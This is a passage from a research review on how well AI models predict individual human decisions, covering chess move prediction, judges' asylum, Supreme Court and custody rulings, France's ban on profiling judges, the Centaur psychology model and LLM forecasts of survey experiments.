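| Without each side's first 5 moves | 47% | 81% | 95% |
| Without each side's first 15 moves | 11% | 26% | 55% |

A system can identify a player with 98% accuracy while getting nearly half of that player's moves wrong, because a small advantage in prediction adds up over many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and a wrong one predicts 50%. In a game where the player makes 40 moves, the right model will lead by two correct predictions on average, but luck typically shifts the difference by four or five. Over 100 such games, it will lead by 200 on average, while luck typically shifts the difference by only about 45.

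Players can be identified from their mistakes at least as well as from their good moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified 98.9% of players using only moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 98.3% using all moves.

Other methods identify players without building a full model of each one. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to give games by the same person similar representations. Given 100 games by one player, it picked the right player from thousands of candidates 98% of the time. It also worked on grandmasters after training on amateurs. The network that matches players to prototypes in Maia4All needs only about 20 games to recognise one of 1,100 players with 89% accuracy, but it was trained on those players.

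*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether models of eight elite players, including the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, could reproduce games between them. The models learned only from the players' games against opponents outside this group. Hanna had the models play one another and compared their openings with those in 1,609 real games among the eight. With one of the two main methods, matching each model to its real player gave a closer fit than any of the other 40,319 ways of assigning models to players. This is good evidence that the models captured individual differences, although only in openings, which elite players largely prepare before the game.

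McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that these methods could unmask people who play anonymously. The methods could also let someone practise against a model of a future opponent. During a game, knowing the best move is still more useful than knowing what the opponent will probably do.

### Does thinking longer make a move harder to predict?

Chess records could be used to test the effect of deliberation by comparing quick and slow choices, but the papers on Maia and Allie apparently do not report prediction accuracy by time spent on each move. Allie comes closest, since it predicts thinking times as well as moves. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between its predicted and actual times, so how long someone will deliberate is fairly predictable.

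Dziwniel and Lu provide indirect evidence by grouping moves according to how much of the player's starting time was left. The accuracy figures are for the smaller of their two clock-aware models.

| Time left on the clock | Average thinking time | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 4.5 seconds | 54.8% |
| 20% to 50% | 4.5 seconds | 59.4% |
| 5% to 20% | 2.4 seconds | 59.6% |
| Less than 5% | 1.2 seconds | 59.1% |

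These figures give little support to the idea that moves are harder to predict when players think longer. Players thought for the same average time in the top two groups, yet prediction accuracy differed by almost five points. Between the second group and the last, thinking time fell by nearly three quarters and accuracy hardly changed. But the groups contain different kinds of position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. Positions with plenty of time left come mostly from early in the game, and Zhang and colleagues found that predictions improve as a game goes on, with a sharp jump near the end.

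Even a breakdown of prediction accuracy by time spent on each move would be hard to interpret, because people think longest about difficult positions. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that strong blitz players took longest when the best move was only about a tenth of a pawn better than the second best. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia's accuracy rose steadily as this gap widened, since a position with only one good move often has an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. Predictions would therefore be less accurate for moves that took longer, even if thinking time itself had no effect on accuracy.

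This may explain a result in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which analysed 106,391 moves from slow games. The longer a player had spent on a move, the more likely it was to differ from an engine's choice. This does not show that thinking made the moves worse or less predictable. A fair experiment would give similar players the same positions with randomly assigned time limits and compare how well a model predicts each group's moves.

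Good thinking could also make a move easier to predict. Suppose that players in a hurry find the best move in some position half the time. An engine that always predicts the best move will then be right 50% of the time. If more thought raises the share of players who find it to 70%, the engine's accuracy also rises to 70%. The engine needs no information about the players, because it can work out the best move itself.

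Every generation of Maia predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. Tang and colleagues explain that people try to avoid mistakes, and that mistakes are more random than good moves. The result is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because sorting moves by quality itself produces part of the difference. A program that always predicted the best move would be right whenever players chose that move and wrong whenever they didn't, regardless of what they were thinking.

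Comparing players of different strengths avoids this problem. In Tang and colleagues' test, the strongest version of Stockfish matched 36.9% of the moves by players rated up to 1600 and 44.6% of those by players rated above 2000. More thinking time, like more skill, should bring players closer to the best move. Dziwniel and Lu found that people with less than 5% of their time left made serious mistakes on 11.6% of moves. Their model made them at almost the same rate, 11.4%. When they changed its inputs to show plenty of time on the clock, the rate fell to 9.0% in the same positions. This suggests that more time would have prevented some of the players' mistakes, although the test measured only the model's response to the clock.

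A predictor may need to do some of the calculation itself to benefit from a player's good reasoning. Looking ahead made the first Maia worse at predicting ordinary players, but it made Allie better at predicting players rated 2300 and above. Zhang and colleagues let Allie search longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer, though a fixed amount of search predicted moves almost as well. A model can also do this calculation without explicit search. Maia-3 does not look ahead, yet it predicted moves better overall than Allie did, even when Allie searched. Its largest gains over Allie without search were on very strong players.

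### What fast games cannot show

Most moves in blitz games take less than five seconds, so these results are weak evidence about how well AI can predict decisions that people consider for an hour or a week. A few seconds may be enough to recognise a familiar pattern and check a line or two, but not to reconsider a whole plan. Zhang and colleagues leave slower games to future work because most online games are fast, which makes it harder to gather enough data on slow ones.

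The available results for top players do not show whether careful thought makes moves harder to predict. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading masters of the past century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, well below the scores for ordinary online players. This may be because Maia-2 learned from online games that were much faster than traditional tournament chess, and because it puts everyone rated above 2000 in a single group. The researchers also do not separate fast games from slow ones. Adding a search lowered accuracy to 26.3%, so a poor choice of method could explain low accuracy as easily as deep thought could.

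Chess also has an agreed goal, which most decisions lack. An engine can work out what a good player will do because both are trying to win. Someone choosing between two jobs may reason just as well, but a forecaster cannot work out which one they will choose without knowing how much they value money, free time or living near family. Judges' written rulings provide a test of slower decisions, for which the judge must also give reasons.

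## Judges' rulings and the French law against predicting them

Judges have to consider the evidence before they rule. If deliberation made decisions unpredictable, a few facts known before the hearing would be of little use in forecasting a ruling.

### Asylum decisions

People who fear persecution in their home country can apply for asylum in the United States, where immigration judges decide many of the cases. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the outcomes from facts known when a case opens. Their data covered 602,500 records from about 20 years. Judges granted asylum in 35% of them, so always guessing denial would be right 65% of the time. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on the fifth of the records they had held back.

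| Facts used | Outcomes predicted |
|---|---|
| None (always guess denial) | 65% |
| Nationality and language | 70% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and date of the summons | 78% |
| All the recorded facts | 82% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% accuracy from the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality alone, but the detailed results put it at 76%. The 82% figure may not be an early forecast, because Chen, one of the researchers, lists it as the result "at case completion" in the slides *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts*. The best score that clearly uses only facts from the start of a case is therefore 78%.

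A judge's identity can predict outcomes without any information about the applicant. Suppose two judges hear 100 cases each, and one grants asylum to 10 applicants while the other grants it to 60. Always guessing denial is right in 130 of the 200 cases, or 65%. Guessing denial for the strict judge and approval for the lenient one is right in 150 cases, or 75%. This is a crude kind of individual prediction, because it treats all applicants who appear before the same judge alike.

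Real differences between judges can be even larger. According to *Asylum Decisions Depend on Judge Assigned* (2017), by TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, the chance of asylum in San Francisco and Newark ranged from 3% to 90% depending on the judge. But some of the information that a judge's identity adds in the table is probably about the court. Dunn and colleagues found that 51% of applicants succeeded in New York State and only 23% in Florida, and courts hear different mixes of cases, as TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* explains.

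### The US Supreme Court

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court read written submissions, hear oral arguments and often take months to rule. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used a random forest to predict whether the Court would reverse the decision under review. The model used facts such as the legal issue, the court the case came from and each justice's past votes. The researchers retrained it for every term from 1816 to 2015, using only data from earlier terms. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of the Court's decisions and 71.9% of the justices' votes.

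Lawyers often use the simpler rule of always guessing reversal. That rule was right in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms in the data, but it would have done badly earlier, since the Court reversed in only 40% of cases over the whole period. A better baseline is to guess whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms. This gets 67.5% of decisions and 66.2% of votes right, so the model's advantage was less than three percentage points for decisions and nearly six for votes. The model also did worse relative to both rules under John Roberts, who became Chief Justice in 2005.

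One of the model's inputs was the time since the oral argument, which keeps growing until the Court rules, so a forecast made on the day of the argument would have less information than the model eventually used. This input is useful because quick decisions are rarely contested. In three recent terms, almost all of the ten fastest decisions were unanimous. The justices probably take longest over the cases that divide them, so, as in chess, this pattern doesn't show that thinking longer makes a decision less predictable.

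People may be better at this task than the model. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) lists an accuracy of 80.8% for a crowd of forecasters in FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction contest, though on only 450 cases.

### Language models and the problem of memory

These two models are about a decade old and used coded facts. Language models can process a description of the dispute, which should improve their predictions, but the ruling may also be in their training data, so a correct answer could be recall rather than prediction.

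Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, measured this problem with 110 Supreme Court cases that each posed a yes-or-no question. They first gave ten language models the facts and the question, without saying which justice to predict. The models gave the Court's actual answer 91% of the time, whereas always choosing the more common answer would have been right 57% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to the models recalling the rulings. This is plausible because the rulings dated from June 2025 or earlier and several of the models were released in mid-2026.

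The researchers then asked for the answers of two justices in each case, the author of the Court's opinion and the author of the dissent. They withheld the justices' names and described each one with a profile, which they made as follows:

1. Have a language model read the justice's earlier opinions.
2. For each opinion, have it answer 14 questions about legal philosophy, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose.
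3. Average the answers across opinions.

Because the two justices always disagreed, a model that ignored the profiles would score exactly 50%. With the profiles, average accuracy was 62% and the best model reached 71%, so the profiles evidently helped. Most of the gain remained when the researchers left out the question closest to party politics. But the models were right about 83% of the justices who wrote the Court's opinions and only 41% of the dissenters, so they often predicted the Court's answer for a justice who had dissented. A model might also recognise a justice from the profile and reproduce that justice's vote from its training data. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate memory from reasoning. The cleanest test would use cases decided after the models were trained.

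The text of a ruling can also reveal the outcome to a model that has never seen the case. Zambrano points to studies that reported 97% to 99% accuracy on decisions of France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation. The court introduces the appellant's argument with one phrase when it upholds the earlier ruling and another when it overturns it. A program could score very highly by learning these phrases.

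Zambrano predicted French appeal judges' rulings on whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both. He used a language model only to extract the facts, such as what each parent had asked for, and trained ordinary classifiers on them. For each of 13 judges, he compared a personal model, trained on that judge's rulings, with a general model trained on about 15 to 39 times as many rulings by other judges. With random forests, the personal model did better for all 13 judges, scoring 85 on average against the general model's 79 on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally. With each of the two other methods, the personal model did better for nine of the 13.

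These results may exaggerate how much the judge matters. The facts came from the judgments, which judges write once they know the outcome, and one extracted fact was whether each parent was fit to look after the child. Many cases also involved several children, and if siblings were split between the training and test data, the personal models had an unfair advantage because they had been trained on rulings from the same family.

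Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, modelled 13,937 decisions of British employment tribunals, giving the judge's identity more weight in some cases than in others. Their model's improvement over its rivals was largest for the rarest and most ambiguous kinds of outcome. This fits the idea that the judge matters most where the law leaves room for choice, but the model also differed from its rivals in other ways. The training data for its underlying language model may also have included some of the decisions.

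### What predictability shows about a judge

An accurate forecast reveals very little about how well a judge deliberates. Suppose two judges each deny 90% of asylum applications. Judge A listens carefully and grants asylum to the 10% of applicants with the strongest evidence, while Judge B picks 10% at random. A forecaster who always guesses denial will be right 90% of the time for both. To tell the judges apart, a researcher would need to know what evidence each applicant presented, but the court records used in the asylum studies do not contain that evidence.

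Rulings are predictable partly because judges apply the law consistently. Dunn and colleagues note that a large-scale violent conflict might rightly decide the outcome for everyone from a particular country at a particular time. In Zambrano's custody cases, the parents' requests and the child's wishes were by far the most useful facts, and leaving them out cut the general model's score from 79 to 61. French judges may rule only on what the parties have asked for, so we would expect this result if they follow the rules.

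Bias requires different evidence, such as a forecast that improves when it includes legally irrelevant facts. Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, found that trends over time and the judge's characteristics were the strongest predictors of asylum decisions, and that news and local weather might also matter. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) reports that the political climate and differences between judges had the most influence. Political climate is harder to interpret than weather, because a new government may change the rules judges must apply.

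Judges would also decide some asylum cases differently from one another. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) estimate that two judges with hearings at the same court on the same day would reach the same outcome in about 78% of cases, compared with 67.5% if outcomes depended only on each court's overall grant rate. Their estimate uses 92,218 cases filed between 2007 and 2014. Critics of the asylum courts have long argued from grant rates that applicants are playing "refugee roulette". Auerbach and Sobel reply that these rates don't show how often judges disagree, because two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree about every case or about none.

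Because only one judge decides each case, Auerbach and Sobel's estimate depends on the assumption that evidence missing from the records would influence both judges in the same direction, and about as strongly as the recorded facts do. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with anything from 63% to 88%. Auerbach and Sobel also count as not granted the applications that were withdrawn, abandoned or closed in other ways. These make up 60% of the total, and judges can agree about them without weighing the merits, so they may agree less often about contested cases.

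Auerbach and Sobel conclude that earlier condemnation of the judges was largely unsubstantiated. They are right that grant rates alone cannot prove that judges disagree, but their own estimate of 78% agreement is not reassuring, because it means the choice between two judges would decide the outcome for more than one applicant in five. In New York, six of the 20 busiest judges differed from their colleagues by more than 30 percentage points on average.

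The most worrying possibility is that some judges make up their minds before the hearing. Dunn and colleagues found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearing sessions, and they suggest that these judges may rely on snap judgments. But a judge who denies almost every asylum claim is predictable for that reason alone, and Chen's slides show that judges with higher grant rates hold more sessions. The link might reflect how often judges grant asylum rather than how carefully they listen. Comparing judges with similar grant rates would be fairer. A more direct test would be to have judges record a provisional decision before each hearing and count how often they change it. Judges may not volunteer, since Zambrano reports that they tend to take offence at the idea of experiments on their consistency.

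### The French ban

In France, much of this research would be a crime if it used judges' real identities. Article 33 of the justice reform law of March 2019 bars anyone from reusing the identities of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they do their work. Zambrano gives the maximum penalties as five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban still allows predictions based only on the facts of the case. In Zambrano's custody study, leaving out the judge lowered the performance of random forests by about five points.

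The ban was a compromise over putting court decisions online. Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement n° CL721*, argued that no European country hid judges' names and that hearings were public, so the law should restrict reuse of the names rather than hide them. Their amendment lapsed, but the final law took a similar approach. In an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the governing party called for a ban on profiling to protect the working of the courts. Another amendment there was meant to prevent rankings that would label one judge harsher than another, or more inclined to side with women than with men.

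A group of deputies asked France's constitutional court to review the reform. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2019-778 DC* (2019) upheld the ban, which took effect two days later. The court accepted that profiles could lead people to choose their court or judge strategically, and it found that the ban did not violate the right to a fair procedure.

That concern is realistic. Dunn and colleagues propose a tool to show asylum seekers which court would give them the best chance, so they could move to its area. Moving might be sensible for each applicant, but the tool would favour those who could afford to move. Assigning cases at random prevents people from choosing a judge within a court, but not from choosing the court.

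Supporters of the ban also worry about pressure on judges. The blog post *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, whose author testified to the official inquiry that preceded the law, says the inquiry feared personal campaigns against judges and a loss of trust if people came to think that rulings depended on who the judge was. Judges who expect to be ranked might also rule closer to the average to avoid attention. The rankings could also be misleading. If Auerbach and Sobel are right, simple comparisons of grant rates have given asylum judges a worse reputation than the evidence supports.

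The main objection to the ban is that judges exercise public power, so the public has an interest in knowing whether they exercise it evenly. If similar people get very different rulings from two judges at the same court, the fault lies with the court, and hiding the comparison does not help those people. A ban also blocks good analysis along with bad. Auerbach and Sobel could correct the earlier studies only by making their own comparisons of judges. Banning public analysis also doesn't keep judges' habits secret. Zheng and colleagues note that lawyers often read a judge's past opinions to anticipate a ruling, so people with experienced lawyers may still benefit from knowledge that published figures would give everyone.

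Some research is still possible. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with words from the French dictionary, such as "Anatole" and "Gargote", and kept the real names separate from the rulings throughout. He could then test whether judges differ, but a parent cannot use his results to learn about the judge in their own case. Pseudonyms also give limited protection at a court with few judges. A narrower law could ban the sale of judges' profiles to litigants while allowing research and journalism, although published research could still help people choose a court.

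## Choices in psychology experiments and the Centaur model

Most models of how people choose work for only one kind of decision, such as chess moves or court rulings. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to build a single model for any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. Participants in these experiments make many small decisions, such as which of two slot machines to play or whether to take some money now or wait for a larger sum.

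Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta trained on general text. The researchers trained it further on Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They converted each experiment to text by hand, so that a person's whole session reads as a transcript of the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. They left Llama's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to raise the probability of each response a person had given, but not to predict the rest of the transcript.

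Centaur predicts each choice from the transcript up to that point. Psych-101 contains little information about people's age, education or personality, so Centaur can tell two participants apart mainly by what they have already done in the session.

### What the scores mean

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. Computing e^(−s) converts a score s back into a typical probability. For example, a model that gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69, and e^(−0.69) is 0.50.

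| Test | Specialised model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.56 (57%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.44 (64%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.61 (54%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.51 (60%) |
| Three options instead of two | 0.98 (38%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.42 (66%) |
| Logical reasoning | none | 1.92 (15%) | 1.65 (19%) |

The percentages are the typical probability a model gave to the option the person chose, not the share of choices it predicted correctly. If a model gives the chosen option 80% nine times and 1% the tenth time, it has predicted 90% of the choices correctly, but its typical probability is only 52%.

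Centaur beat the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The gain on new people, from 57% to 64%, is modest. The gain was much larger in the game with three options, mainly because the specialised model did badly there. The researchers had fitted that model to a game with two options, and its score was barely better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing among three.

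The specialised models also used the same settings for every person tested, while Centaur could adjust to someone's habits as the session went on. Models fitted to each person might have come closer, and in one experiment they did. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated good or bad. One simple rule counts the good ratings. Another relies mostly on the best expert, giving the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Binz and colleagues mixed the two rules:

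value = σ × (weighted ratings) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

Suppose that only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. A is worth 1 whatever σ is. B is worth 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ), which is 0.7 for a person with σ = 0.8 and 1.35 for a person with σ = 0.4. The first person will therefore tend to choose A, and the second B. Using two numbers for each person, σ and how consistently they follow these values, the formula fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison favours the formula somewhat, because the researchers fitted and scored it on the same choices, though their measure penalises extra parameters. They needed Centaur to find the formula, which they did by looking at choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler rule missed.

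The 64% figure often quoted as Centaur's accuracy comes from a different test. In an earlier experiment, participants guessed what other players would do in four economic games. Some players were human, and others were artificial agents with matched statistics. Binz and colleagues put Centaur in the place of a participant, and it guessed the human players' choices correctly 64% of the time and the artificial players' 35% of the time. They took this as a sign that Centaur behaves like a person, since the original participants had also found the artificial players harder to predict. The 64% figure does not measure how often Centaur correctly predicts a participant's next choice. A score of 0.44 also corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, but only by coincidence.

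Centaur's uncertainty also predicted people's response times well, and better than Llama's did. People took longer to respond when the forecast was less certain, but as in chess, this may only reflect how hard the choices were.

### How much comes from choice history

Someone who has pressed the same key eight times in a row will probably press it again, and a program can learn this without information about what the key does, as the key-press program did. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the psychological task from its input. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the choice history from its input.

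The original paper contains some of the evidence for this. In two experiments, one of them on choices between gambles, Binz and colleagues estimated how well any model could do if it treated each choice separately. Centaur did better than this supposed ceiling because it could also use the person's other choices. When they made it predict each choice without the others, it only matched the specialised models and got about halfway to the ceiling.

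Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the input in three ways on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always output "J", it again beat them on all four, although a model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur's predictions did get worse on every task after each change, so it was not ignoring the instructions altogether.

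The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and Ding left the rest of the transcript unchanged, so it still showed a person pressing different keys. An observer who reads that someone must always press "J", and then sees them press "I" repeatedly, should stop expecting "J". Centaur's failure to follow the instruction matters if researchers want to use it as a simulated participant, but a good predictor of this person's choices would also have disregarded the instruction.

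A broader test suggests that choice history only partly explains such models' accuracy. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed information in stages from the transcripts of 27 experiments. In one version, they kept the person's choices but replaced what the person had seen, and the outcome of each choice, with generic placeholders. This destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their scores below chance. The 75.7% figure probably overstates how much the models depend on the task, though. A model with no useful information should still score at chance, so the below-chance scores suggest that the strange text also disrupted the models' predictions.

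Binz and colleagues do not appear to have answered the critics directly. The closest thing to a reply is a result in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), whose authors seem to include Zhu. They tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data and found that it made better predictions than an unadapted model, with an average effect size of 0.28. This kind of effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. The result shows that Centaur did not just memorise the experiments in Psych-101, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a tendency to repeat or alternate choices would also carry over to new tasks.

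Centaur's reliance on people's earlier choices may explain why it is less convincing when it simulates a participant from start to finish. Binz and colleagues ran it this way on a few tasks, feeding its own choices back to it, and reported human-like results. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur sometimes failed to switch at all in a task where the better option becomes the worse one partway through. Plain Llama predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur but behaved more like people when it generated all the choices itself. A model can score well by predicting that people will continue their earlier pattern, but when it generates the choices, it may just continue its own.

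Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models a description of how one well-known learning task works. The models came close to Centaur's results without any training on people's choices in the task, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour does not amount to explaining it, and that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions.

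These objections are strong against Centaur as a theory but much weaker against it as a predictor. Someone's earlier choices are evidence about that person, and a forecaster has no reason to ignore them. The main problem for prediction is that this evidence may not exist outside the laboratory. A participant in an experiment may make a hundred similar choices in half an hour, but few people choose a career or a medical treatment often enough to leave a comparable record.

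### Helpful assistants are worse predictors

Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper also introduced Psych-201, which contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, about three and a half times as many people as Psych-101. They used it to compare base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models that had also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into a helpful assistant. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. The average effect size was 0.11 in comparisons with models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 in comparisons with models trained to reason step by step.

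The gap has widened in newer models. For Alibaba's Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the effect sizes were:

| Generation | Disadvantage compared with the base model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Overconfidence in post-trained models could explain only part of the gap. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that gives A a 60% probability scores 0.67 and one that gives A 95% scores 1.23, though both would name A as the likelier choice. But post-trained models also name people's responses correctly less often than base models do, which overconfidence alone would not explain. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what base models have learned about human mistakes. The gap was among the largest in reasoning experiments, which fits this explanation, though it was also large in experiments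 on language.

These effects are small, and base models are still improving with each generation. Centaur shows that further training can help if the model is trained to predict people's choices. Still, most people and companies use post-trained assistants, and a base model may predict human choices better than these assistants do.

The base version of Qwen2.5-72B had the best average score on Psych-201, 1.557. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to the response a person gave (e^(−1.557) = 0.21). That is much worse than random guessing between two options, which gives 50%, but much better than guessing among ten, which gives 10% and a score of 2.30. The two collections contain different experiments, so the gap between 1.557 and Centaur's 0.44 doesn't show that Centaur is several times better.

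### Predicting what share of people will gamble

Psychologists have studied choices between gambles for decades, and one of the best models of these choices combines their theories with machine learning. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, built the model on an older theory called BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"). According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), BEAST assumes that people choose by imagining a few possible outcomes, often in a biased way.

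Suppose someone can have $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. The gamble is worth $3.20 on average. A person who imagines outcomes in proportion to their real chances will usually picture winning $4, and so will gamble. If the person treats winning and losing as equally likely, the gamble seems worth only $2 on average, so the certain $3 looks better. The $3 also looks better to someone who thinks mainly about the worst outcome. BEAST adds the estimated average value, the imagined outcomes and random noise for each option, and the simulated person takes the option with the higher total.

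To get a forecast, a program simulates many such people and counts how many choose each option. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) simulated 1,500 people for each pair of gambles, using the same population-wide settings throughout without fitting them to any real person. Plonsky and colleagues' model, BEAST-GB, uses this forecast as one of its inputs, along with other psychological features of the gambles. It then applies gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

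BEAST-GB won CPC18, a competition to predict choices between gambles. It also predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on large data sets and than dozens of existing behavioural models. According to the 2019 version of the paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, the competition covered 270 choice problems and had two tracks. *PsychFM* (2020), which used the same data, distinguishes predicting the average choice rate from predicting one person's next gamble. The record held by models derived from BEAST was for predicting average rates.

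BEAST-GB's success is therefore evidence about predicting proportions, and an accurate proportion reveals little about which people will take the gamble.

People's reasons for gambling may depend a good deal on the gamble itself. In research by Fuławka and colleagues, described in TU Dresden's *New TUD study* (2026), participants explained each choice in their own words, and language models identified their reasons, such as avoiding a big loss. The reasons shifted systematically with the structure of the problem. This could help explain how a model can predict the proportions so well without information about the individuals.

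### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models can also predict averages in experiments they have never seen. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In each experiment, different groups saw different versions of some material, such as a persuasive message. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version, then compared the simulated answers to predict 469 effects, meaning differences between the groups' average answers.

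The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. They remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling the results. An earlier version of the study, summarised on Stanford's *AI and Behavioral Science* page, reports a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. The correlations were lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, but experts' pooled forecasts did no better.

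GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice the real size. A correlation doesn't reveal this error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Those predictions correctly identify the most effective message, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether any of the messages is worth the money.

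An effect is also a difference between averages, so a model can predict it exactly without predicting whose minds the message changed. This may be why GPT-4 did so well despite its post-training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, but their main result is still about groups. Training brought the models' predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers in studies left out of the training data.

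Some kinds of influence require predicting only how people react on average. A propagandist who sends everyone the same post, for example, doesn't need to predict how any one reader will react. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

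### Does it help to know more about the person?

Adding more participants to Psych-101 would probably do little to improve individual prediction. Oh and Gobet found that each doubling of the training data improved their models less than the previous one, and the last doubling raised their largest model's score by only 0.008. Models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting new people in familiar experiments, although larger models were clearly better on unfamiliar ones. If neither more people nor a bigger model helps much with familiar experiments, the obvious next step is to add information about the person.

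Binz and colleagues tried this with Psych-201. Before each transcript, they added an imaginary interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores, where these were available. It made almost no difference, with effect sizes ranging from −0.02 (slightly worse) to 0.02. The interview did not help even in developmental experiments, where researchers know that age affects people's choices.

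This result casts doubt on the common practice of telling a language model to answer as, say, a 35-year-old Canadian with a degree. Personal information could still be useful, however. The models had no special training in using these details, and after a few choices the transcript may have been a better guide to the person. A short list of facts also contains much less information than the long self-reports that researchers use to build digital twins.

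What someone does in one task seems to be more informative about what they will do in another. Centaur could not learn such links because Psych-101 does not connect the same person's choices across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did tasks from two of four groups: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding patterns, and dealing with other people. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in a new task from a transcript of their choices in another task and any choices they had already made in the new one.

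The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, did better than Centaur on people it had not seen, including when the two tasks came from different groups. Averaged over the eight reported combinations of task type, its score was 0.89 against Centaur's 0.94, which raises the typical probability from 39% to 41%. Some of this gain probably comes from training on the 12 tasks, which Centaur had not had. But the researchers also tested the model with another person's earlier transcript, and found that the improvement depended on using the right person's choices.

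How people make one kind of decision does help predict how they make another, but only slightly. It is unclear how long this connection lasts. Participants typically finished all their tasks in 36 minutes, so the connection could partly reflect boredom or carelessness that day. A model that had learned to detect those would be much less useful for predicting the same person's choices a month later.

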